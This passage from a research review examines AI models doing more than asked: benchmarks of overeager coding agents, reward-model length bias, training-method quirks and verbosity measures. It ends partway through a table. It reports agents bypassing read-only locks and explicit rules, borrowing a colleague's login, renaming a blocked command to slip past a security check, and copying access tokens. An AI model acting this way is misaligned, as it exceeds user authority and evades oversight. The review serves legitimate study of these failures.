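The rise from 0.0% to 17.1% therefore comes from GLM-4.6, a Chinese model running inside Anthropic's product. Claude's rate rose by about 12 points. A stated boundary clearly helps, but how much depends on the tasks. GLM-4.6's 17-point rise came from a hand-picked set. When the researchers varied four other features of the tasks at the same time, removing the boundary raised the model's rate by only 2.6 points.

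In *SNARE*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), many of whom had worked on the earlier benchmark, found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of 10,000 runs. They kept rules of the earlier kind and added one that flags a run if the folder ends up with a file added or removed that the user hadn't asked for. They acknowledge that this rule also flags changes the user would have accepted. For example, an agent that writes a small test script and doesn't delete it could count as overeager.

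The extra rule may have changed the results a great deal, as the rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the two benchmarks suggest:

| Agent product | *Overeager Coding Agents* | *SNARE* |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 19.6% |
| Codex | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 42.8% |

OpenHands, an open-source agent, went from the best of the four to the worst. Qu, Liu and colleagues suggest that their rule caught stealthy changes that the earlier benchmark missed. But the same rule would also make OpenHands look reckless if it simply leaves more working files behind. In one of their scenarios, the text explicitly gives permission to clean up several files, yet all 19 combinations of product and model that ran it were flagged. Such a uniform result seems more likely to come from the scoring than from 19 separate lapses.

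*SNARE* also added pressure to its tasks. A prompt might say that a demo starts in five minutes, or end with "Feel free to clean up anything else", which could reasonably be read as permission to delete old files. The software also picked the kinds of scenario that had triggered the most flags so far. The researchers therefore describe 19.51% as the rate at which they could provoke the behaviour, not the rate in ordinary use.

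### Continuing real sessions

Lim and Neo (2026) used a more natural setting in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. They took 100 recorded sessions of developers working with Claude Code and cut each one off partway through. A model then played the developer and the computer for up to three more exchanges, while the model under test took over as the agent. They tested three models in three situations, for 900 audits in total.

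In one situation, the developer only asks questions, such as why some code is slow. Kimi K3 edited files in 31 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. When a developer asked Kimi K3 why a program hid an error instead of stopping, it agreed with the criticism and changed three files. In another session, a developer asked DeepSeek V4 Pro how feasible a change would be, and it made the change. The models had instructions to make the smallest change that did the job, so it is hard to argue that these edits followed the prompt.

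A model judged whether each agent had edited, created or deleted a file. A human checker agreed with it in seven of ten sample cases. In the other three, the agent had changed only comments or notes, which the checker didn't think mattered. When the sample is weighted to represent all the sessions, only 55% of the flagged cases would count by the checker's standard. If that share were the same for every model, Kimi K3's rate would fall from 31 to about 17. Ten cases are too few for a precise correction, but they show how much the rate depends on which changes users mind, and some people ask "why is this slow?" because they want it fixed.

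In another situation, the developer asks for a change to a file that turns out to be read-only. The models bypassed the lock in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so most often. Because the requested change required editing that file, many people would regard the lock as a mistake and be glad that the agent removed it. Others would want the agent to ask first, especially in the session where GPT-5.6 Terra recognized a second lock, removed it too, and never told the user.

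Lim and Neo settled part of this disagreement by adding an explicit rule that agents must not edit or unlock read-only files. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra then never did so, but Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 of 100 sessions, sometimes after acknowledging it. These violations are the clearest evidence of a model exceeding its authority, since no reasonable user could think the rule permitted them.

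The models overstepped less often in the third situation, where the agent's own login failed and a colleague's was available. They used the colleague's login in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so most often. These rates may be too low, because in some of the other sessions the agent never came across the colleague's login.

A second judge scored all the sessions on a broader scale from 1 to 10, where 1 means that the agent stayed within its mandate. The score depended on whether each action was necessary, would surprise a reasonable user or crossed a stated limit. Running tests or adding a missing import did not count against the agent. The averages were 1.53 for Kimi K3, 1.50 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1.38 for GPT-5.6 Terra, and about seven in ten sessions scored 1. The models mostly kept to the task, even in situations designed to encourage overreach. These results call for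 some caution because DeepSeek V4 Flash did all the judging and is closely related to DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### What developers report

Developers have described similar behaviour in the reports they publish with new models, and Lim and Neo quote three of these reports. Moonshot reports that its model Kimi K3 shows "excessive proactiveness" when it meets small problems or unclear requests, and suspects that training on long tasks is the cause. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes rare attempts to get round restrictions in pursuit of a user's goal. In one case, a security check blocked the command "git", and the model gave the command another name. In a case from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, a user asked the model to keep a job running. When the job stalled, the model copied access tokens to another machine to restart it.

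Anthropic and OpenAI found their cases by monitoring real use inside their own companies. This makes the cases more realistic than benchmark tasks, although outsiders can't inspect the data. The quoted passages give no rates to compare with the benchmarks. They show that three developers independently noticed the problem, and that in the Anthropic and OpenAI examples the model was trying to finish its assigned task rather than adding work for its own sake.

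### One cause or only one name

Scope expansion and numeric overshoot could have a common cause. In both, the agent does more than the user wanted, often because the user didn't state a limit and the agent faced no penalty for the extra work. Both decrease when the limit is explicit. GPT-4o came much closer to 512 words when the request said "at most", and overeager actions became rarer when the prompt stated what the agent could do. But clear instructions improve most kinds of behaviour, so this is weak evidence for a shared cause.

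The evidence against a general tendency to do more is stronger. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 fell short of the quota in six of nine PushBench tasks with 100 items, yet the same product and model had the highest rate of overeager actions of any shared combination in *Overeager Coding Agents*. A general tendency would explain the second result but not the first. Similarly, Kimi K3 kept its answers under every word cap on average, but it broke an explicit rule about read-only files in 13% of sessions.

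Scope expansion may not be a single tendency. Lim and Neo tested three models, and each was the worst of the three in a different situation. The software around the model also matters a lot. In *SNARE*, the choice of agent product accounted for 56% of the explained variation, and the choice of model for 21%. If the main cause were the model's own preference for doing more, one would expect the choice of model to matter most.

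Some kinds of scope expansion resemble overshoot more than others. An agent that unlocks a file or borrows a login to get the requested result misjudges which methods it may use, but it produces no more than the user wanted. Editing files in reply to a question is more like padding a list, because the user asked for no edits and got several.

A single task could test whether agents stop too early or do too much. A user might ask an agent to fix any three of a project's six failing tests. An agent that fixes two has stopped too early, and one that fixes five has exceeded both the number and the scope of the request. If exceeding the number and exceeding the scope have a common cause, models that edit files when users only ask questions should also tend to fix a fourth test, even after controlling for the agent product. If they don't, the two failures probably have different causes.

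## How training rewards can favour more

The judges used in training may have a slight bias towards longer answers, and a scoring rule may penalise a shortfall more than an excess. Reinforcement learning can turn these slight advantages into a habit, so a model may write 140 words when asked for 100, even though its developers didn't intend it.

### From a small bias to longer answers

Suppose that a judge compares two answers of equal quality, one of them 50 words longer, and picks the longer one 55% of the time. To learn from many such comparisons, developers usually fit a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a score r and assumes that

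P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that leads by 1 point wins 73% of the time. A win rate of 55% corresponds to a lead of 0.2 points. If the answers differ only in length, the reward model learns to add 0.2 points for 50 extra words, or 0.004 points per word.

When developers train the language model against these scores, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that the new one doesn't drift into strange text that happens to score well. If β is the strength of this penalty, the ideal result of the training follows a standard formula, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use in their analysis:

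new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r/β).

The smaller β is, the more each difference in score matters.

Now let the score include a term aL, where L is the length in words and a is the length coefficient. With a at 0.004 and β at 0.4, the ratio a/β is 0.01 per word, so an answer that is 100 words longer gains a factor of e, or about 2.7, in relative probability. If the starting model's lengths follow a bell curve with a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of 50, and the rest of the score doesn't depend on length, the new distribution is proportional to

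e^(−(L − 200)² / 5,000) × e^(0.01L).

Completing the square in the exponent gives a constant times

e^(−(L − 225)² / 5,000).

This is the same bell curve moved up by 25 words. In general, the mean rises by the variance of the lengths times a/β, which here is 2,500 × 0.01. The share of answers longer than 300 words rises from 2.3% to 6.7%.

A weaker penalty makes the shift larger. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used a β of 0.04, and at that strength the same 55% bias would add 250 words. Real training may add fewer, because it can stop long before the ideal result and real lengths don't follow a perfect bell curve.

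The shift also depends on how much the lengths varied to begin with. If a model asked for 100 words already writes answers close to that length, with a standard deviation of about 10 words, the same bias adds only one word. Length bias should therefore mostly lengthen answers to requests that don't state a number. This is consistent with *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, where the newer models wrote long critiques by default but stayed within a stated range.

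But the formula treats each request separately. A model that learns to write more when a request doesn't state a length might also write somewhat more when one does, especially if it can only roughly track how much it has written.

### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues trained Llama-7B, a small open-weight model, on three sets of preference data. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. In Stack, the answer with more upvotes on a technical website counted as better. In RLCD, a model wrote both answers and was prompted to make one of them unhelpful. The table shows how often the longer answer won in each dataset and how the length of Llama-7B's answers changed, in tokens.

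| Dataset | Longer answer won | Length before | Length after | Reward gain explained by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 100 | 230 | 98% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 203 | 257 | 47% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 59 | 94 | 73% |

The last column comes from comparing answers from before and after training within the same 20-token length band. On WebGPT, scores within a band hardly rose, so nearly all the improvement came from answers getting longer.

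They then threw out the reward model and rewarded length alone, using

1 − |L / T − 1|,

where T is a target of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A panel of OpenAI models, standing in for human judges, compared the results with the starting model's answers:

| Dataset | Win rate with the reward model | Win rate with the length-only reward | Win rate for the longest of eight answers |
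|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The length-only reward reproduced almost all of the apparent benefit of learning from preferences. But that reward peaks at a target length and falls on both sides, like the reward for exact lengths in *LARFT*, so the experiment doesn't show that judges always prefer longer responses.

The last column supports the same conclusion. Sampling eight answers from the starting model and keeping the longest produced longer texts on WebGPT than the length-only reward did (141 tokens compared with 118), but those texts won less often. Training towards a moderately longer target therefore seems to have changed the content of the answers as well as their length. The penalty for moving away from the starting model probably helped, since without it the length-only reward had a win rate of only 53% on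 WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

These experiments also show how training magnifies a bias towards length. In the WebGPT data, always choosing the longer answer agrees with the human judges only 55.7% of the time. Yet the correlation between score and length was 0.72 when a reward model trained on this data scored eight answers to the same question. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward model had low confidence on most pairs, and that its most confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer. Length is easier to learn than accuracy or relevance, so a reward model can come to rely on it far more than the human judges did.

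In their results, the formula is a good guide to the direction of the effect but a poor one to its size. Under the formula, tripling β should cut the increase in length to a third. The increase fell from 130 tokens to 20 on WebGPT and from 54 to 47 on Stack, but rose from 35 to 38 on RLCD. The Stack answers were already close to the length limit, which may explain part of the mismatch.

Preference training does not always lengthen answers. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, the model's answers fell from 203 tokens to 148. These shorter answers beat those from ordinary training 57% of the time. Balancing had much less effect on the RLCD data, where the correlation between score and length only fell from 0.67 to 0.62.

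### Newer reward models

A longer answer may contain more useful information, so a correlation between length and score isn't necessarily a fault. To isolate length, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature. In one pair, the short version lists three benefits of exercise in ten words, while the padded version takes 41 words to list the same benefits, with phrases such as "muscular fortification through resistance training".

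The tests covered four reward models and three general models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). The padded version won 60.1% of the time. The general models differed most from human judges on length and vagueness.

The bias has reversed in some of the newest reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school-level mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer (184 words) and a wordier rewrite of the correct answer (477 words). An unbiased reward model should choose the concise and wordy correct answers over the incorrect one equally often.

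An older reward model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, often chose correct answers when they were wordy but did no better than chance when they were concise, so it was rewarding length rather than correctness. Several newer reward models too often chose a concise wrong answer over a wordy correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for wordiness, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this went too far.

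A reward model can reasonably mark down a 477-word solution to a school problem, but it should not score it below a wrong answer. A model that does so has a negative length coefficient in the formula. With a/β at −0.01, the mean in the earlier example would fall from 200 words to 175. Developers who train against such a model should expect shorter answers, including some that are too short, unless other parts of the training favour longer ones.

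Some preference data contains little length bias. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, analysed HH-RLHF, a collection of about 169,000 pairs from Anthropic. The preferred texts averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, a difference of about three words, and the two texts in most pairs were nearly equal in length.

This makes HH-RLHF an unlikely source of a strong preference for longer answers, but an average can hide biases that cancel out. The dataset covers both helpfulness and safety, and judges might favour fuller answers to ordinary questions but brief refusals of dangerous ones. Length did have some predictive value, because giving it to a reward model as a separate input raised a standard measure of accuracy from 0.74 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. A toxicity score helped more, raising the measure to 0.80.

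A reward model's bias can also pass into the data for later models. For *PiKa*, a set of training examples built around difficult instructions, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) had a model write several answers to each instruction and scored them with a reward model. They paired the highest-scoring answer, marked as preferred, with the lowest-scoring one, marked as rejected. If the reward model favours long answers, or short ones, these pairs will teach the same preference. This is an inference from how they built the pairs, and they did not measure it. The answers in *PiKa* average about 1,300 tokens, but that may be because difficult questions need long answers.

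### Side effects of removing the bias

Subtracting the length bias from the reward is one remedy, but it can also change the model's other habits. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a recent reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, and repeated each setting four times. The table compares the results with no penalty and with the 8-point penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
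|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the changes in them, not the training as a whole.

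Lamparth and colleagues argue that the training pressure moved from length to confidence. Expressions of doubt add words, and reward models already tend to score them lower. Fein and colleagues found that the accuracy of the reward models they studied fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty.

According to the formula, when two features vary together, a reward for one also moves the other. For example, suppose answers that are 50 words longer contain one more phrase of doubt on average. A penalty that shortens answers by 25 words should then also remove an average of half a phrase of doubt per answer, even though nobody penalized doubt.

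This account explains the rise in confidence better than the fall in trivia accuracy. A small model may also need some words to work out an answer, and the penalty removed them. The two explanations make different predictions about a model that reasons privately before answering, because a penalty on only the visible answer would still let it reason at length.

Length may also be linked to flattery. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers by eight models to Reddit posts where other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, so a length penalty could favour agreement. But in their training experiment, a length penalty had no significant effect on flattery.

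Standard checks can miss a bias that remains after a correction. Lamparth and colleagues applied one published correction to five reward models, and the average correlation between score and length across all questions fell from 0.316 to 0.037 in absolute value. However, training and selection compare answers to the same question. Within single questions, the four newer reward models all ended up favouring shorter answers on a set of general requests, three of them more strongly than they had favoured either longer or shorter answers before. On mathematics problems, all five ended up favouring longer answers.

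None of the 30 published works surveyed on reducing such biases measured whether the trained model became more confident, so it is hard to know how common this side effect is.

Retraining reward models on counterexamples gave mixed results. When Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which a padded answer lost, the models' disagreement with people about length fell by only 3.4 percentage points. For flattery, which the models had favoured less than people did, the same method raised disagreement from 40.6% to 44.4%.

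### Scores that forgive excess

A score for following length instructions can also favour overshoot, without any human judge. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues used such a score in *LIFEBench*. For a request to write an exact number of words, an answer that overshoots by a fraction d of the target scores

100 × e^(−2d),

and one that undershoots by the same fraction scores

100 × e^(−5d).

An answer 20% too long scores 67, while one 20% too short scores 37. The penalty for excess is gentler because a user can delete extra words more easily than add missing ones. This makes sense for a student collecting material for a debate, but it treats an exact target partly as a minimum.

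Consider a model that can't count well, so that each answer ends up either 20 percentage points above or 20 points below the length it aims for, with equal probability. Its average score depends on where it aims:

| Length aimed for | Score when it falls short of its aim | Score when it exceeds its aim | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% below the target | 13.5 | 100 | 56.8 |
| The target | 36.8 | 67.0 | 51.9 |
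| 20% above the target | 100 | 44.9 | 72.5 |

A model that maximized this score would aim 20% too high. Its answers would then be either exactly right or 40% too long.

The gap between 51.9 and 72.5 exaggerates the effect of the uneven penalties, because aiming 20% to either side makes half of the answers exactly right. It is fairer to compare 72.5 with 56.8, the average for aiming 20% too low. Errors of exactly 20 points are also unrealistic. If the errors instead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, the uneven penalties still favour overshoot, but only modestly. The best aim is then about 9% above the target, which averages 66.1 compared with 63.5 for the target itself. Aiming 20% too high averages 62.9, slightly worse than aiming at the target.

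Pass-or-fail checks can have the same effect. Suppose a request says to use a certain word at least three times, and a program checks the answer. If a model always lands one use above or below its target, with equal chance, it passes half the time when it aims for three and every time when it aims for four. Thirty uses would also pass. Aiming above three is right for this request, because three is a minimum. But if most checks in training set a minimum and few set a maximum or an exact number, the model might learn to leave a margin above any number it is given. If most checks set a maximum, it might learn to leave a margin below the number instead.

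We can only infer whether this has happened to real models. *LIFEBench* is a test rather than a training method, and there seems to be no public evidence that a developer trained a model on its score or on checks that strongly favour one direction. The reward in *LARFT* is symmetric, so it doesn't favour overshooting. The uneven score also can't explain why models undershoot on very long requests, where it would penalize them most.

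### Rewards for correct answers

Developers often train models to reason by giving them problems whose answers a program can check. The reward may be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, so no human or model judge can introduce a length bias. But this reward does not penalize length either, so a correct solution of 20,000 tokens receives the same reward as one of 200.

A model rewarded only for correct answers is much like Bostrom's paperclip maker, which loses nothing by counting its paperclips again. If another 1,000 tokens of checking raise the chance of a correct answer from 98% to 98.1%, they increase the model's expected reward, even though a user might prefer a faster answer. Unless developers penalise length, only the maximum answer length limits this checking.

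DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, wrote longer and longer answers as training went on. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that part of this growth may have come from a detail of the training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), although many people took the longer answers as a sign that the model was learning to reason more carefully.

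GRPO works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a program gives each one a reward.
2. The method calculates each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
3. It raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of every token in those with a negative one.
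4. It divides the effect on each token by the length of the answer.

The last step, dividing by the answer's length, causes the problem. Suppose two of four answers are correct, so correct answers have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. Each token in a wrong answer of 200 tokens gets a penalty of 1/200, or 0.005, while each token in a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens gets a penalty of only 0.0005. The method therefore discourages the choice to stop after 200 tokens ten times as strongly as each choice to keep going in the longer answer, so among wrong answers, training favours longer ones.

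For correct answers, the same division favours brevity, because each token in a short answer gets a larger boost. The two effects could cancel if nothing in a partly written answer indicated whether it was on the right track, but there are often signs, such as a calculation that isn't working out. A model could then learn to stop early when an answer is going well and to keep writing when it isn't.

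Liu and colleagues removed both divisions, by length and by standard deviation, and called the result Dr. GRPO. Wrong answers no longer grew steadily longer during training, and the model reasoned about as well as before with fewer tokens. This is good evidence that the division contributed to the growth, though it doesn't show how much of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's growth came from it. They also examined popular open-source versions of PPO, an older method, and found the division by length in all of them. The mathematical definition of PPO doesn't contain it, so some developers may have introduced the bias without knowing.

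*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports a later result that fits this account. A small Qwen3 model trained with GRPO wrote much longer answers when it was wrong than when it was right. On its own, this is weaker evidence than the Dr. GRPO experiment, because models tend to write longer answers to hard problems and also get them wrong more often.

Many newer training methods no longer divide by the length of each answer. DAPO, for example, divides by the total number of tokens in the whole group, so that a token counts equally in a short answer and a long one. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a project to train a medical reasoning model, adopted this change so that long answers would no longer be penalised too little. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, lists seven methods besides Dr. GRPO that don't divide by the length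 of each answer. This bias may therefore matter less for recent models, although the leading companies rarely publish such details. Removing the bias also doesn't add a penalty for length itself.

### Reasoning past a sufficient answer

Having no penalty for extra tokens suggests that reasoning models will often continue after they have found a good answer. One could measure this by counting the tokens that follow the first appearance of the correct answer in the reasoning. If the answer appears after 400 tokens and the model stops at 1,600, three-quarters of the reasoning came after it.

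Those 1,200 tokens aren't necessarily wasted, because the model didn't know for certain that it was right. Suppose a model's first answers are correct on 90 of 100 problems, and it then uses 1,000 tokens to check each answer. If the checks correct five of the ten wrong answers and spoil one of the right ones, the model gains four correct answers for 100,000 tokens, or 25,000 tokens each. That would be worthwhile for a mathematical proof but not for a trivia question. A reward for correctness alone teaches the model to check in both cases.

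Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-Zero with its base model on 500 mathematics problems. Both models sometimes stopped to reconsider, using words such as "wait", and the trained model did so more often. Reconsidering didn't necessarily go with higher accuracy, which casts doubt on the idea that longer reasoning is always better. But this doesn't show that reconsidering was useless, since a model may reconsider most often on the problems it finds hardest.

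The base model already reconsidered its answers before any reinforcement learning, so the reward can't have created the habit from nothing. It more likely strengthened a habit the model had picked up from text.

Evidence from more recent models is about extreme length rather than unneeded reasoning. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts that make models write far too much. They tested ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their method picks random points in another model's internal map of tokens and turns them into text prompts. It then changes the prompts step by step to produce longer output, while tracking how rare such prompts are in the original random set.

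The search found very long outputs from every model, sometimes with as few as 200 attempts. But the prompts are artificial strings, not requests a person would make, and Eshra and colleagues warn that their probabilities don't estimate how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. They scored the outputs for length and, with the open-weight models, for repetition. They didn't score whether the model had already given a sufficient answer, which may be hard to define when the prompt makes no sense.

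## Does the preference for more come from pretraining or from preference data?

A model that writes more than a request calls for could have picked up the habit at several stages of training. If people tend to add rather than remove, a base model could learn the same tendency from their text. If judges favour longer answers, the habit could come from preference data, and training can magnify even a slight bias of this kind, as explained in the previous section. Instruction tuning is a third possible source, since a model trained on 400-word example answers may write 400 words even when 100 would do.

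| If the habit comes from | Base model | After instruction tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Overshoots | Still overshoots, unless the examples correct it | Still overshoots, unless the judges favour brevity |
| Long example answers | No consistent overshoot | Starts to overshoot | Changes little |
| Preference data | No consistent overshoot | No consistent overshoot | Starts to overshoot |

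Researchers have to test the same model before and after each training stage to find where the overshooting began, because a finished model that overshoots fits every row of this table. More than one stage may contribute. If a model ran 5% over its targets as a base model, 5% over after instruction tuning and 30% over after preference training, most of the excess would come from the preference data, but some would come from pretraining.

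### The human habit of adding

In *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (2021), Adams and colleagues gave people problems they could solve by adding or removing something. The tasks included stabilizing a Lego structure, improving a miniature golf course, making a grid symmetrical and revising a summary. People tended to add, even when removing something was simpler and took fewer steps. The tendency was stronger when they were asked to improve a design than when they were asked to make it worse. Santagata and De Nobili note in *More is More* (2024) that another group later replicated three of the eight experiments.

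*More is better* (Winter et al., 2023) found a similar pattern in a large collection of American English, where words for increases, such as "add" and "more", were more common than words for decreases, such as "subtract" and "less". A base model would learn these frequencies from its training text.

Word frequencies might explain why a model that has to suggest a change suggests an addition, but they don't explain why it would write 140 words when asked for 100. A text can use "more" in every sentence and still end after 50 words. Pretraining text also contains many articles with titles like "10 tips for better sleep", which usually list that many tips, so pretraining could just as well teach a model to stop at a stated number.

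### Addition bias in language models

Santagata and De Nobili gave similar problems to several language models, usually 1,000 times per model. The table shows how often the models added something. For the palindromes and the towers, it counts only valid answers. For the soup, it counts only answers that added ingredients and removed none. The Llama column combines two sizes of Llama 3.1, and the Mistral column combines Mistral 7B with Mathstral, a related model for mathematics.

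| Task | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make "abb" a palindrome by adding or removing a letter | 99.5% | 100% | 97.9% | – |
| Do the same with "abab" | 99.4% | 100% | 67.3% | – |
| Make Lego towers of four and five bricks equal | 76.4% | 100% | 1.9% | 100% |
| Improve a soup with 5 ingredients | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | – |
| Improve a soup with 50 ingredients | 27.5% | 2.5% | 0% | – |
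| Improve its own summary (longer result) | 1.6% | 40.8% | – | 59.4% |
| Improve someone else's summary (longer result) | 38.4% | 39.4% | – | 75.1% |

When asked which arithmetic operation to perform on two numbers, every model suggested addition or multiplication more often than subtraction or division. Another task was to change a sandwich recipe that included banana, chocolate or pineapple. Llama always removed the odd ingredient and added nothing. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually removed it too, but also added something else in 45% to 74% of its answers.

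The summary task is the most relevant here because it is the only one that measures the length of a text. GPT-3.5 Turbo shortened its own summary 98.4% of the time, although it nearly always added a letter to the palindromes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also shortened summaries more often than it lengthened them, and only Mistral 7B usually made them longer. A model's preference for adding things to a puzzle is therefore weak evidence of whether it will write too much.

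Many of the additions were also reasonable. A soup of broth, carrots, peas, garlic and seasoning might well be better with an onion. The phrase "the fewest number of pieces" in the Lego prompt could mean using few new bricks or ending up with few bricks in total, which may be why Llama nearly always removed one. The models were also told to imagine being "a regular person" in a scientific study, so they may have been imitating how people answer. None of the tasks stated how much was enough. The study is good evidence that some tuned models favour additions in some tasks, but all the models were already tuned, so it doesn't show which stage of training is responsible.

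### Differences between finished models

Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, introduced YapBench, which measures how much models write when a very short answer is enough. It has 304 prompts of three kinds: unclear messages such as "help", factual questions such as who wrote *1984*, and requests for a single line of code. For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest answer that was still correct and clear. A model's score on a prompt is

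max(0, L − B),

where L is the length of its answer in characters and B the length of the short one. They took the median score for each kind of prompt and averaged the three medians. Reasoning that the user doesn't see doesn't count.

The test covered 76 models, the newest from late 2025. The table shows five of the ten briefest models, with the number of extra characters for each.

| Model | Average | Unclear message | Factual question | One line of code |
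|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.7 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GLM-4.7 | 66.3 | 138.5 | 58.5 | 2 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 70.2 | 55.5 | 153.5 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 75.7 | 30 | 42 | 155 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.8 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |

Writing too much isn't simply a sign of a weak model or a strong one. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, had the lowest average of all 76 models, and GPT-5 had the lowest median on factual questions, at 8.5 extra characters. A model's verbosity can also vary by task. Grok 4 Fast added almost nothing to a line of code but about 150 characters to a fact.

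Newer models scored slightly higher, but the correlation between score and release date was only 0.21 across the 57 models with known dates. Release date therefore accounts for about 4% of the variation in scores. If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would still appear about one time in eight.

Borisov and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to training after pretraining. This is plausible, because developers pretrain on much of the same public text, which probably wouldn't by itself make some models so much wordier than others. But the models also differ in size, text filtering, example answers and preference data. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5.2 differ in all of these, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of any one. Most YapBench prompts also contain no number, so the benchmark measures how much a model writes by default rather than whether it stops at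 a stated amount.

Default length seems to be a stable trait of each model. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, collected at least 30 answers from each of 18 models to 279 open-ended questions. Two answers to the same question differed in length by 486 characters on average when they came from the same model, and by 1,511 when they came from different models. In five open-weight families, the length difference between models grew by 31.5% from 2024 to 2026. Developers' training methods may have become less alike, but the same increase would occur if every model wrote 31.5% more.

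### Growth in output length

Other measurements show much faster growth than YapBench does. DatologyAI's *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, that average output length on benchmark questions grew about 2.2-fold a year for models without reasoning and about fivefold a year for reasoning models. Reasoning models now write about eight times as much as models without reasoning. At 2.2-fold a year, an average of 300 tokens would become about 1,450 in two years.

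These figures are compatible with YapBench's results. Benchmark questions are often hard, and a model may need many steps to solve them, whereas YapBench uses easy prompts and doesn't count hidden reasoning. Much of the growth therefore probably comes from training models to work through difficult problems. The growth shows that models write more than they used to, but it doesn't show whether they write more than the task needs, or whether the increase comes from pretraining or later stages.

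### What happens when developers change one thing

Comparing two models is much more informative when they share most of their training. In *Ministral 3*, Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) mixed long reasoning examples into the instruction-tuning data so that their instruction-tuned models would reason at greater length. As the share of these examples increased, the models did better on science and mathematics, but their answers also began to include too much backtracking and internal monologue for a general chat model. In one printed answer, the model repeatedly checks the solution to a problem about number bases, in sentences that begin "Wait". The result is direct evidence that long examples can produce long answers without any preference data.

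They also suggest that their models differ in verbosity from Alibaba's Qwen 3 because Qwen 3 had an extra stage of reinforcement learning on reasoning. That is weaker evidence, since the two families differ in many other ways.

Short examples can have the opposite effect. DatologyAI, whose business is selecting training data, trained models to answer questions about images using either a standard dataset or its own version with concise, correct answers, and kept everything else the same. At four billion parameters, the model trained on the standard dataset gave answers about 1.9 times as long, a ratio calculated from DatologyAI's cost and accuracy figures. The model trained on concise answers was also 14 percentage points more accurate. DatologyAI calls this pretraining data, but it consists largely of questions with written answers, so it resembles instruction-tuning data more than ordinary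 web text.

Training against a judge can also create excess length, as experiments by Singhal and colleagues and by Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) show. *How2Everything*, the 2026 paper, trained three tuned models to write step-by-step instructions for everyday tasks, rewarding instructions in which a model judge found no critical failure. The answers grew to as much as 1.34 to 1.53 times a reference length, but stayed close to it when a separate reward for keeping to that length was added. The prompt fixed the number of steps, so the extra length probably came from longer steps.

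Example answers and rewards can therefore each make a model write more, but this doesn't show how much each contributes in an ordinary model or whether the base model already tended to do so.

### Base models that stop too early

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues report a small test of four base models in the appendix to *LIFEBench*. They gave each model all 360 tasks and asked for exactly 8,192 words on each. Because base models don't reliably follow instructions, they included worked examples in the prompt.

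| Base model | Average words written | Refused outright | Objected but wrote something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,090 | 4.0% | 2.4% |
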